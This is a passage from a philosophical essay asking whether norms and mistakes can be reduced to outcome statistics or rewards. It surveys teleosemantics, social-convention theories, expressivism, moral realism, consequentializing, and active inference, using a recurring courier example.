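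The theory therefore reduces malfunction to past outcomes, specifically those that caused further copies, however rare those outcomes were. They are not the outcomes in a learner's own record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes versions of the theory on which conditioning can also select behaviour, much as natural selection selects hearts. A habit that persists because it brought rewards would then have the function of bringing them. This suits the reductive view but has an odd consequence for the courier. If the habit of taking the shortcut persists because the shortcut brings a reward of 10, a trip that crosses private ground and brings that reward is a complete success.

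A defender can look for the norm in some other history, such as that of the rule against trespassing. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff reports the common objection that the theory can't handle contents that had no relevance in evolution, presumably including parcel delivery. Millikan answers that functions can be derived. If a brain mechanism has the function of producing behaviour that fits the circumstances, its products inherit functions from it, even when the circumstances are new.

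### The frog and the black dot

The best-known difficulty for Millikan's kind of theory is saying what a frog's eye has the function of detecting. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving, and in a pond most such things are flies. Suppose someone rolls a lead pellet past a frog and the frog swallows it. The frog's eye has made a mistake if its function is to detect flies, but not if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection doesn't determine which description is right, because snapping at one kind of thing is exactly as useful as snapping at the other as long as the two coincide. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the general problem as indeterminacy, which arises when a theory allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one.

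Defenders reply that selection depends on causes as well as correlations. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so thumping isn't a function of the heart. This reply works for hearts but doesn't settle the case of the frog. Frogs got food by responding to small dark things, so both the responding and the eating helped them survive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Neander holds that the frog's signal represents a small dark thing, because selection could only favour sensitivities that frogs' eyes had, and no frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutritional value. Frogs can still make mistakes on this view, since one with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Millikan looks instead to the systems that use the signal, and a frog's digestion needs food rather than small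 dark things.

Perhaps both are right, and the eye performed its function while the feeding failed. But then whether the snap was a mistake depends on which part of the frog we ask about, and the history of selection doesn't settle which part is relevant. The case of the courier who crosses only on Saturdays raises a similar difficulty. Causal history rules out many of the patterns that fit the frequencies alone, but it can still leave more than one.

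Even if biologists could settle every function exactly, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to do anything. David Papineau, who defends a theory of this kind, insists on this point in his part of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999). Human knuckles have arguably evolved for hitting people, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to use them that way. He calls the inference from function to obligation a "vulgar, and indeed dangerous, error". In his view, beliefs have the biological function of being true, but whether a person ought to seek the truth depends on moral or personal values. An elderly man who avoids finding out his risk of cancer because he knows it would upset him isn't obviously doing anything wrong.

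Papineau also reports John Broome's argument against a simpler idea, that wanting something is enough to produce an "ought". Suppose the courier wants the most pay and has to take the shortcut to get it. This implies only the conditional "if you want the most pay, you ought to take the shortcut", not the plain "you ought to take the shortcut". Similarly, "John necessarily has a wife" doesn't follow from the facts that John is married and that, necessarily, married men have wives. So a reductionist who starts from what a learner wants or finds rewarding needs a further premise too.

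### Staying in existence

Another biological tradition bases norms on a living thing's present organization instead of its ancestry. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, object that the historical account mainly explains how parts came to be there and treats the complex organization of organisms as a side issue. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) starts its account of norms from thermodynamics. A rock lasts if nothing disturbs it, but an animal is far from equilibrium with its surroundings and falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and matter. Processes that help keep the animal going are functional for it, and those that undermine it are dysfunctional.

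Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use a similar idea in *Defining Agency* to say what an agent is. An agent must be an individual distinct from its environment, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms, sustaining itself by doing so. They find that even very simple systems resembling the first cells can qualify. They don't require an agent to be alive, and Tomczyk uses this in *I Act Therefore I Live?* to argue that groups of people, and people combined with machines, can also be agents.

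On the self-maintenance view, an act is a mistake if it threatens the system's continued existence. The accidental double would have norms as soon as it existed, which many people will find more plausible than Millikan's verdict. But whether an act threatens survival depends on its likely outcomes. An engineer could reward a learner for each hour it stays in working order, and the learner would grade its acts in much the same way. The view therefore does little to rule out re-encoding. It does add a reason for choosing that reward over others, since the standard comes from the kind of thing the learner is.

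But few human norms have anything to do with survival. Crossing private ground doesn't endanger the courier, and people admire someone who dies to save a stranger. A defender can say that habits and social roles also sustain themselves, so a law-abiding courier who crosses endangers the habit of obeying the law, if not their own life. This makes the account too permissive. Smoking is also a self-sustaining habit, so each cigarette would be a success by that habit's own standard. The account still needs another way to determine which self-sustaining patterns should continue.

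### Norms as patterns that other people enforce

Many social scientists think crossing is a mistake because of how other people treat it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) develops this view in unusual detail and without any rewards. It models a person as having something like a large language model in the brain, which has learned from the surrounding culture to continue patterns. The person takes in a situation, recalls relevant memories, in effect predicts what someone of their kind would do, and then does it.

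In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is even less likely to eat the apple, and she will recall this rule in many other situations that involve apples. She avoids eating a plate without having to remember anything.

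Leibo and colleagues define norms in terms of conventions. A *convention* is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. That is, replacing some of a person's memories of one action with memories of another would make the person more likely to take the second action, and replacing a larger share would have a larger effect. Behaviour is *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages its opposite, among people who are mostly strangers to each other. On this definition, crossing is a mistake if the town conventionally disapproves of it.

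A sanction here is information that changes which action seems the likely continuation, not a negative reward. People have to learn that a frown or a gesture means disapproval. Sanctions also affect bystanders. When someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister's conduct was inappropriate, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister suffers nothing.

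Leibo and colleagues have two main objections to explaining behaviour by rewards. The modeller has to choose the reward values from outside the model, and small changes in their order can completely change the result. Fixed rewards also make it hard to explain how people acquire new tastes. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives influence people, but they think that listing the options, working out the consequences and choosing the highest expected value is itself a norm. Economists and engineers learn this norm and enforce it, for instance when economists reject a paper that ignores it.

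The theory does without reward but still relies on statistics. By predicting what comes next, the network learns regularities in what people do, say and disapprove of. A courier that learned this way wouldn't switch routes merely because the shortcut paid 12, unless couriers usually switch for that much. But if other couriers began to cross and nobody objected, it would gradually start crossing too, even at the old rate of pay. Its behaviour depends on the frequency of precedents, while the cost-counting courier's depends on the frequency and price of crossings. This supports the claim that outcome statistics aren't enough for human norms, but suggests that statistics about other people might be.

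Leibo and colleagues also argue that their theory is simpler than its rivals, because it can reproduce everything that reward explains with a single mechanism. A person who has the goal of maximizing profit in mind will continue the pattern by doing profitable things. This is the re-encoding objection in reverse, with rewards rewritten as norms, and it has the same weakness. If either theory can imitate the other, their agreement about behaviour doesn't show which is more basic. The appeal to simplicity isn't decisive either, since the single mechanism is a vast network that has absorbed a whole culture, norms included. (The paper openly takes society as given and has less to offer on how culture began.)

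Expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania don't know some of the trade-offs in bow design and mostly justify their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way. This fits the theory well, since the makers clearly aren't calculating outcomes. But the Hadza get most of their meat with these bows, and hunters may have abandoned worse designs long ago, so outcomes could have shaped the tradition without any maker tracking them.

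The most serious objection is that, on this theory, a community can't be wrong about its own norms, except in applying them. Leibo and colleagues say that norms need not be fair or efficient. The first person to object to child marriage in a village where everyone supports it would be violating the norm. We can use the theory to describe her, predict the sanctions against her and explain how she might eventually win. But because the theory explains what it is to have norms, and not which norms to have, it provides no standard by which she was right from the start.

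### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, also look for norms in communities, but they make no assumptions about what goes on in anyone's head. They want a definition that works for people, animals and computer programs, and they propose three tests:

1. *Regularity.* Do the members become more alike in some respect?
2. *Social maintenance.* If the members lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the regularity disappear? (It also counts if the same community maintained it earlier and people have since internalized it.)
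3. *Multiple equilibria.* If similar communities start again under similar conditions, do they sometimes settle on something different?

The second test requires that members have a *stake*, which means that they act as if they care about something others can affect. The third reflects the arbitrariness of many norms. These are some of their cases:

| Case | Regularity | Social maintenance | Multiple equilibria | Result |
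|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in a dry landscape all drink at one water source | Yes | No | Not needed | The environment explains it |
| Trading firms race to react faster than their rivals | Yes | Yes | No: always the highest possible speed | Competition explains it |
| Landowners and labourers in an Indian village share crops on the same terms | Yes | Yes | Yes: similar villages use other terms | Norm |
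| Pricing programs keep prices high and punish undercutting with price wars | Yes | Yes | Yes: prices varied across 1,000 identical runs | Norm |

The pricing programs matter most for the question of reduction because they are reinforcement learners, each learning only from its own profits. If they have a norm, a group can have a norm even when its members have only outcome statistics and a reward. Reductionists can take this as an existence proof, at least for norms in this thin sense.

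It also shows that a norm in this sense need not be a good one. A program that lowers its price breaks the norm and does worse as a result, but its customers benefit. Anagnou and Salge don't claim otherwise, since their tests detect norms without assessing whether they are good.

Whether a convention counts as a norm can depend on incidental facts such as group size. In a game in the paper, 24 language models meet in random pairs and choose among ten names, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 otherwise. They settle on a shared name that varies from run to run, so the convention passes all three tests. In a follow-up with two words per game, slight preferences added up in larger groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from two to about ten thousand depending on the model and the words, every group that agreed chose the same word, so the convention no longer counted as a norm.

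That points to a problem with the third test. Suppose every human society would forbid people to kill their neighbours for fun, no matter how many times history was rerun. The prohibition would then not count as a norm under this test, and rules with more compelling reasons behind them would be more likely to fail it. The test seems to pick out *conventional* norms, such as which side of the road to drive on. That category is useful, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they call an act wrong.

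### Norms as attitudes

Allan Gibbard defends a form of *expressivism*, the theory that moral statements express attitudes instead of reporting facts. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that someone who calls an act wrong expresses acceptance of norms that make it appropriate for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he treats judgements about what to do as something like plans. A courier who thinks crossing is wrong has ruled out crossing in every situation of that sort, including ones that will never arise.

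A speaker then considers an act a mistake if it goes against norms that the speaker accepts. A person who says that crossing is wrong isn't reporting the statistic that 80% of the town accepts a norm against it, and could say so even if everyone else in town disagreed. Gibbard's view can therefore account for the reformer in the village. She expresses a norm that her neighbours reject, and anyone who shares it will say that she was right from the start.

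Someone can accept a norm without deciding whether it applies in every case. In *Weak and strong necessity modals*, Silk (2022) argues that "must" applies a requirement to the situation as it actually is, while "ought" leaves open whether the requirement holds in that situation. The courier can accept that couriers ought to keep off private ground without yet deciding that a courier carrying insulin must stay on a flooded road.

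The classic objection comes from Peter Geach. Someone who says "if crossing is wrong, then paying a friend to cross is wrong" hasn't called crossing wrong and may think it perfectly fine. So "crossing is wrong" can't express disapproval there, yet it has to mean the same as it does by itself, or the following argument would be a play on words:

- Crossing is wrong.
- If crossing is wrong, paying a friend to cross is wrong.
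- So paying a friend to cross is wrong.

Gibbard answers with pairs $\langle w, n \rangle$, where $w$ is a complete way the facts might be and $n$ is a complete system of norms, which forbids or permits every act in every situation. A statement rules out some of these pairs. "The ground is private" rules out pairs in which the ground is public in $w$. "Crossing is wrong" rules out pairs in which $n$ permits crossing in the situation $w$ describes. The conditional rules out only those pairs in which $n$ forbids crossing but permits paying a friend to cross. Anyone who accepts both premises has ruled out every pair in which $n$ permits paying the friend, so the conclusion follows.

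This gets the logic right, but critics doubt that it explains the logic. A courier who hasn't thought about crossing and one who has decided that crossing is permissible both lack any plan against it, but only the second thinks it is permissible. Gibbard therefore has to add an attitude of *permitting* and explain why it conflicts with forbidding. If he stipulates that the two are inconsistent, he has assumed part of what he set out to explain. In the collection that contains Silk's chapter, Nate Charlow suggests that some of Gibbard's commitments also make it hard to tell his theory from a subtle form of subjectivism, on which moral statements are about the speaker's own standards after all.

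On Gibbard's expressivist view, no description of outcomes means the same as "crossing is wrong", because no description expresses a plan. But accepting a norm is a psychological state, and a scientist might explain how it arises and what it does entirely in terms of learning and evolution. Expressivism allows that this state could be a very large learned penalty. It also holds that calling a norm justified expresses acceptance of a further norm, an account of justification that some people find disappointing.

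### Facts that nothing else explains

Those people may prefer the view that some things are simply wrong, whatever anyone does, wants or accepts. Derek Parfit defends this view in *On What Matters* (2011). He holds that the concept of a reason is too basic to define in other words, and that people grasp it by thinking thoughts that use it, such as the thought that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony. A critic can try to reduce this reason to facts about people, such as the fact that they would endorse avoiding agony if they were well informed and thought about it long enough. Parfit would reply that a creature that didn't care about its future agony would still have a reason to care.

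On the view that facts about reasons are irreducible, a mistake is an act that goes against the balance of reasons there actually are. No statistic is equivalent to that, although statistics may help someone find out which acts cause agony. The view is attractive because it takes moral disagreement at face value. It allows that a whole community can be mistaken, and so can every plan that anyone has ever made. It does not explain, and is not meant to explain, how communities come to have norms.

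J. L. Mackie objected in *Ethics* (1977) that such facts would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect them. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes a sharper argument, starting from evolution's strong influence on what people value. Parents who cared for their children, for example, left more descendants. Either this influence had nothing to do with the irreducible facts, or it led people towards them. In the first case, people's values could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. In the second, natural selection must have favoured true moral beliefs because they were true, but biologists can explain the same beliefs more simply by their effects on survival and cooperation.

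Some realists, notably David Enoch, reply that the match needn't be a coincidence. Selection favours creatures that value survival, and survival is generally good, so selection produces creatures that value something good. Street's side answers that "survival is generally good" is the sort of belief whose reliability is in question. The realist can point out that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on what people have seen. The comparison is partly fair, but we can explain how a tree affects the eye, and no one has a comparable account of how a reason affects the brain. If someone found one, the reason would start to look like an ordinary natural fact.

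The concept of an irreducible reason may also have too little content. If a reason need have no connection with anything that people want, or would want after reflection, then nothing in the meaning of the word rules out that a courier might have an overwhelming reason to count fence posts. Parfit can reply that this is obviously false, but the critic wants to know what makes it false, and "reasons aren't like that" barely explains it. People can also reject irreducible facts and keep their standards. They can go on condemning cruelty, and arguing about what counts as cruel, while admitting that the argument ends in commitments that have no further justification. On this view, someone who consistently doesn't care about cruelty may be making no error of reasoning, which realists find unacceptable.

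Even if Parfit is right, a learner of outcomes could still behave the same as someone who responds to irreducible reasons. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that two acts can't differ *only* in that one is wrong. If crossing is wrong today and permissible tomorrow, something else must have changed, such as the owner's consent, the state of the road or what is in the parcel. In principle, then, a long enough list of ordinary features would pick out exactly the wrong acts in every possible case. Frank Jackson argued in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that wrongness would then be the property of having those features. Realists who reject this conclusion cite pairs of properties such as having three angles and having three sides. Any closed figure with straight sides that has one must have the other, yet many philosophers count them as two properties.

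## Whether every rule can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes

If ordinary features determine which acts are wrong, a theorist can use those features to rank outcomes. The theorist ranks every outcome in which someone acts wrongly below every alternative in which they don't, and tells people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome they can. People who follow that instruction will do what the original rules required. This version of the re-encoding objection is stronger than the one that fines a courier 25 or 1,000 for crossing private ground, because a ranking sets no fine that higher pay could exceed. Moral philosophers call this method consequentializing and have studied it closely, and economists know a similar method for choices that look inconsistent.

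### Rewriting a rule against lying

Suppose Abe thinks he must never lie. *Act-consequentialism* is the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and it leaves open how to rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how to fit a rule like Abe's into this view:

1. Find the feature that makes an act wrong according to the rule. Here, it is being a lie.
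2. Count the act as part of its own outcome. The outcome of a lie is then everything that would be the case if Abe told it, including the fact that he told it.
3. Rank outcomes that contain a lie below outcomes that don't.
4. Apply the act-consequentialist test to the ranking.

A rule against lying can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes mainly by counting the act as part of its outcome. If Abe can only lie or tell the truth, the outcome in which he lies ranks lower, so the ranking makes lying wrong even if nobody would be hurt or ever find out. Utilitarians traditionally looked only at an act's effects, because they cared only about happiness, but the broader notion of an outcome is now standard.

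Ranking outcomes by the number of lies fails when one lie by Abe would stop five colleagues from lying. One lie is better than five, so the ranking requires him to lie, but his rule against lying forbids it. To match the rule, Abe's ranking has to put one lie of his own below five lies by other people. If Bea is one of the five, her ranking has to put the same two outcomes in the opposite order.

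Suppose one lie today would save Abe from telling five lies next week to keep up a pretence. A rule against lying forbids today's lie, but a ranking that counts all of Abe's lies equally would require it. To match the rule, his ranking today has to give special weight to the lies he tells today.

| What the ranking counts | One lie to prevent five by others | One lie now to prevent five of one's own later |
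|---|---|---|
| Everyone's lies | Required | Required |
| The agent's own lies | Forbidden | Required |
| The agent's own lies at the time of acting | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A commenter in the forum thread *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* objects that, because of the word "now", Abe needs a new ranking at nearly every moment and so has no stable set of goals to pursue over time. Another commenter suggests ranking whole histories of the world instead, with all the histories in which Abe ever lies tied for last place. This works as long as he can avoid lying. But if he has to choose between one lie today and five next week, both histories are tied for last, so the ranking gives him no guidance.

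### Two reasons for doing it

In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) argued that whether a theory's ranking of outcomes differs from agent to agent or is shared by everyone matters more than whether the theory is consequentialist. Dreier later proposed the *extensional equivalence thesis*, that for every plausible moral theory there is a consequentialist theory on which the same acts are right and wrong. The general method for constructing one is to rank the outcome of each permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives.

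Dreier also thinks that nothing else matters in a moral theory. On this view, Abe's rule and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Dreier's reason is that people have no idea of a good outcome that is independent of what they ought to choose.

Douglas Portmore also defends the equivalence, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), but does so to find a better moral theory. Portmore finds something compelling in the idea that people are always permitted to bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. Utilitarianism includes this idea but has unacceptable results, such as allowing someone to kill an innocent person for a small gain in total happiness. A consequentialized theory could keep the idea and avoid those results.

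Critics call such rankings gimmicks because the theorist seems to derive them from the verdicts they are supposed to explain. Defenders of Portmore's project answer that people can judge outcomes separately from acts. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, a mother may think that he ought to save the larger group and still prefer that he save the smaller one, which includes her child. Abe has a special responsibility for his own lies, which gives him a reason to prefer other people's lies to his own. When judgements about preferences conflict with judgements about acts, the theorist may revise either. This makes the ranking less of a gimmick, but the resulting theory might no longer match the original rule.

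It also isn't clear whether the ranking explains why an act is wrong or the reverse. W. D. Ross held that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. Christopher Howard gives a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Killing the sixth seems wrong because of what you owe that person, not because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you haven't killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies for the consequentialist that both explanations can be true. The victim's value could give you a duty of respect, which gives you a reason to prefer not killing, and that reason could make killing wrong. This is coherent, but it is hard to see what the preference adds, since the duty of respect seems enough to explain why killing is wrong.

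### Theories that resist

If every moral theory were consequentialist, calling a theory consequentialist would tell us nothing about it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, therefore gives the word as little content as possible. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right just when the world it brings about is at least as good as every alternative. The ranking must cover every pair of worlds and be *transitive*, so that if z is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as x. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

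- *Agent neutrality.* Given the same alternatives, what is right for one person is right for everyone.
- *No dilemmas.* Some alternative is always right.
- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is wrong in every situation in which x is available.

Any theory with a single ranking meets these conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks y as at least as good as x if, under the theory, y is right when x and y are the only alternatives. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one member of each pair is right, so the ranking covers every pair.

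The proof that the ranking is transitive is by contradiction. Suppose that y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is wrong in a choice between x and z, so by dominance it is also wrong when all three are available. If y were right in that three-way choice, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, which contradicts the assumption that z is at least as good as y. So y is wrong in the three-way choice, and the same reasoning about x and y shows that x is wrong there too. All three alternatives are then wrong, so the theory contains a dilemma after all. Brown completes the proof by showing that the highest-ranked alternatives are always exactly the ones that are right.

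One theory that resists is a form of *satisficing*, which means accepting what is good enough. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best alternative would:

| Well-being the agent can choose from | Lowest acceptable level | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 or 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 100, 80 or 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first situation, a world with 100 units of well-being is right and a world with 80 is wrong. In the second, both are right. A single ranking would have to place 80 both below 100 and equal to it, so no ranking fits both situations.

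This result is awkward for the re-encoding objection, because "good enough" is about the plainest example of a norm of acceptability. A fixed threshold would cause less trouble. If 80 units were always enough, a two-tier ranking would match the rule whenever at least one alternative reached 80. If none did, the rule would forbid every alternative, while the ranking would permit them all.

Abe's rule against lying violates agent neutrality. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, but finds that the theory then fits many sets of rankings equally well. No choice depends on whether one outcome ranks higher for Abe than another ranks for Bea, so a theorist can change that comparison without changing what either ought to choose. Brown concludes that there is no single good that everyone ought to maximize. This seems right about "the good", but it is less of an obstacle to re-encoding,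 because an engineer who writes a reward function for one machine doesn't need to compare its rewards with another machine's.

Moral dilemmas are harder to capture in a ranking of outcomes. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, imagines that David has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. Some people think that whatever David does is wrong. A consequentialist can match this verdict by leaving the two calls unranked and forbidding any act that isn't at least as good as every alternative. But if keeping promises and preventing pain are incomparable in the same way, the theory also implies that you face a dilemma when a demon will cause your friend 20 years of agony if you keep a promise to meet her for coffee. You should obviously stay at home. The consequentialist can say that the two values are incomparable only within a certain range, but the only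 support for that range is that it gives the desired verdicts. Suikkanen examines five strategies and finds that each one either misidentifies which cases are dilemmas or relies on unsupported assumptions. Dreier and Brown doubt that there are any moral dilemmas.

A different problem arises when the verdict depends on *why* someone acts. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for a cup of coffee. A decent customer also pays, but does so because the barista is owed the money. On Hurley's reading of Aristotle and Kant, only the decent customer acts justly, or as duty requires. A ranking that leaves out the reasons for acting gives both the same verdict, so it doesn't match the theory even in this case. Adding the reasons fixes the mismatch, but Hurley thinks the ranking then merely reproduces the theory it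 was meant to replace. Many philosophers would respond that the gangster does the right thing and that only his character is bad. If they are right, the ranking doesn't need to include reasons.

### Whether anyone should do it

S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, grants that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart and asks why anyone should adopt the counterpart. He points out that Dreier's and Portmore's reasons are incompatible, because if a theory and its counterpart differ only in notation, neither can be more attractive than the other.

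Schroeder's main argument against Dreier uses a simple theory from Robert Nozick, under which people should maximize happiness but never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and can be traded off between people, while the ban is absolute. Given this difference, it is reasonable to call only happiness "good" and to treat the ban as a limit on pursuing it. A single ranking can combine the two by putting every forbidden act at the bottom, but it no longer shows that happiness and the ban are separate elements of the theory.

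This loss can matter in practice. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong, even though it has a better result than leaving the children unvaccinated. In a combined ranking, the doctor's act may sit just below the lowest-ranked permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. The ranking then doesn't show that the doctor's act is wrong despite its good results, while giving too little is wrong because it does too little good.

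Schroeder finds a similar drawback in health economics. Economists can adjust their measures of disease to reflect who bears the burden, which many think matters. But the simplest calculation adds up healthy years regardless of who gets them, and economists tend to depart from it only when there is a consensus on how to do so. As a result, policy-makers often rely on figures that ignore distribution.

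A ranking of outcomes can also be rewritten as a rule about actions. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, treats whatever makes an outcome good as a reason for or against an action. Under egoism as usually stated, people should bring about the outcome that is best for them. In Hurley's version, they should perform the action that they have the best reasons to perform, and those reasons always concern their own benefit. Both versions give the same verdicts, but Hurley's ranks actions instead of outcomes. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, goes further and turns any set of verdicts into a list of commandments, with one "do" or "don't" for each verdict.

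As with rewards and conventions, being able to rewrite rules as rankings and rankings as rules doesn't show which is more basic. Hurley calls the ranking a "fifth wheel" when the theorist builds it from verdicts already reached about acts. The same objection applies to Sachs's commandments if someone has to calculate the best outcome before writing each one. Defenders of either view need an independent argument about what makes acts wrong.

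### The last apple

Economists encountered a version of this problem when studying whether choices are consistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes nothing when only one is left in the basket, because it is rude to take the last one, but she would have taken one if there had been two.

These choices violate a standard consistency condition, which requires someone who chooses an option from a large menu to choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it (leaving ties aside). The guest chooses this apple when the menu is "this apple, that apple or nothing", but rejects it when the menu is "this apple or nothing". No fixed ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. She also violates Brown's dominance condition, since taking this apple is wrong in one situation and permissible in the other,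 although she could take nothing in both.

The usual fix is to describe the outcomes more fully. When only one apple is left, the guest is choosing between taking the last apple and taking nothing. She can rank taking an apple from a full basket above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Her ranking is consistent because these are three different outcomes.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen returns to people who, much like the rule-keeping courier, first rule some options out and then choose the best of the rest. He shows that we can describe them as maximizing a preference that varies with the menu, but he thinks this formal equivalence leaves out much of what is going on socially.

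John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) asks when someone is entitled to split one outcome into two. His example is Maurice, who finds sightseeing boring and mountaineering frightening:

- Between Rome and the mountains, Maurice chooses Rome.
- Between home and Rome, he chooses home.
- Between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly.

Maurice's preferences seem circular. He can reply that staying at home after turning down a mountaineering trip is a different outcome from simply staying at home. But if people can always make this kind of reply, nobody can have circular preferences, and the requirement to avoid them rules nothing out.

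Broome counts two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is therefore consistent if cowardice is a good reason to avoid staying at home. Otherwise, he has to treat the two ways of staying at home as the same, which makes his preferences circular.

The same test applies to the guest. Suppose another guest takes an apple unless the basket holds exactly seven. He can describe the outcome he avoids as "taking one of seven", which is just as accurate as "taking the last apple". We can reject his description and accept the other only by judging that taking the last apple is rude and that there is nothing wrong with taking one of seven. On Broome's account, the redescription works only because someone has already decided which differences are worth caring about.

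A reductionist can object that Broome asks too much, since we could split outcomes wherever the chooser treats them differently, without judging whether it is rational to do so. A psychologist who wants to predict what guests do might well do this. But then nobody's choices can violate the consistency condition, and the psychologist has only recorded the guests' choices in a new form.

### When any behaviour maximizes something

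If outcomes may include the menu, everyone maximizes something. Let the outcome of choosing $x$ from menu $A$ be the pair $(x, A)$, and set

$$u(x, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person would choose } x \text{ from } A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The person now maximizes $u$ in every choice, whatever they do, because each outcome occurs in only one menu and so no two choices can conflict. If someone chooses differently from the same menu on different days, adding the date and the chooser's name to each outcome has the same effect. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever a person actually does works the same way.

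Nobody can refute the claim that people maximize $u$, because it rules nothing out. We have to find out what the guest would do with a basket of three apples before we can fill in its value. The description "doesn't take the last apple" is more useful because it applies to baskets nobody has seen. It predicts that she will take one of three, and it would be false if she refused.

This makes the triviality worry less damaging to re-encoding in general than it may seem. A short description of outcomes sometimes predicts behaviour in new circumstances, and then it captures something real about the person. But the worry does defeat the argument that a norm must be a preference over outcomes because *some* function fits the person's choices. Some function will always fit after the choices have been made, even if the person chose at random.

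### Preferences written as probabilities

Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, a theory in which the standard takes the form of a probability. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value* (2015), an agent has prior probabilities over outcomes instead of a separate reward. These probabilities represent what the agent expects to encounter, and it chooses plans that it predicts will fulfil those expectations. For example, in this theory a hungry animal looks for food because it "expects" to be fed.

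Suppose $Q(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent follows a certain plan, and $P(o)$ is its prior for that outcome. Part of what the agent minimizes is

$$\text{risk} = \sum_o Q(o) \ln \frac{Q(o)}{P(o)}$$

This term is zero when the predicted probabilities match the priors, and it grows as they diverge. Another term measures how ambiguous the agent's observations will be, and is zero if the agent can always tell what has happened. A designer can translate a reward $r$ into a prior proportional to $e^r$, so that more rewarding outcomes get higher prior probabilities.

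Suppose a courier has a prior of 1% for crossing private ground, and pay makes no difference. If 30% of shortcut trips involve a crossing, the shortcut's risk is $0.3 \ln 30 + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.99)$, or about 0.78. The road never involves a crossing, so its risk is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. The courier takes the road, as the rule requires.

But if crossings fall to 1% of shortcut trips, the shortcut's risk is exactly zero, because that is the rate the courier expects. The courier then prefers the shortcut to a road on which it would never cross, whereas someone who thinks crossing is wrong would want no crossings at all. A prior of exactly zero removes the problem, since any chance of crossing then makes the risk infinite, but this is an infinite penalty in another form.

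The word "expects" can also refer to either a forecast or a standard. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 1% chance of crossing, based on one crossing in 100 trips. After 100 more trips with 30 crossings, the estimate should be 31 out of 200, or 15.5%. If the courier's prior changed in the same way, the courier would become more tolerant of crossing the more often it crossed. The prior can work as a standard only if it stays fixed when the evidence goes against it, and a probability that doesn't change with the evidence is effectively a preference.

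Critics have asked why an agent that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and colleagues reply that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms. Evolution has given them priors that suit their way of life, so a fish expects to be in water and finds dry land very surprising. This answers the critics, but the priors now determine which outcomes the agent seeks, as rewards did before.

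The priors then get their authority from evolution or, for a rule like the courier's, from culture. As with other norms based on survival or convention, this origin can explain why an agent has a standard without showing that the standard is good.

### How the re-encodings do on the three tests

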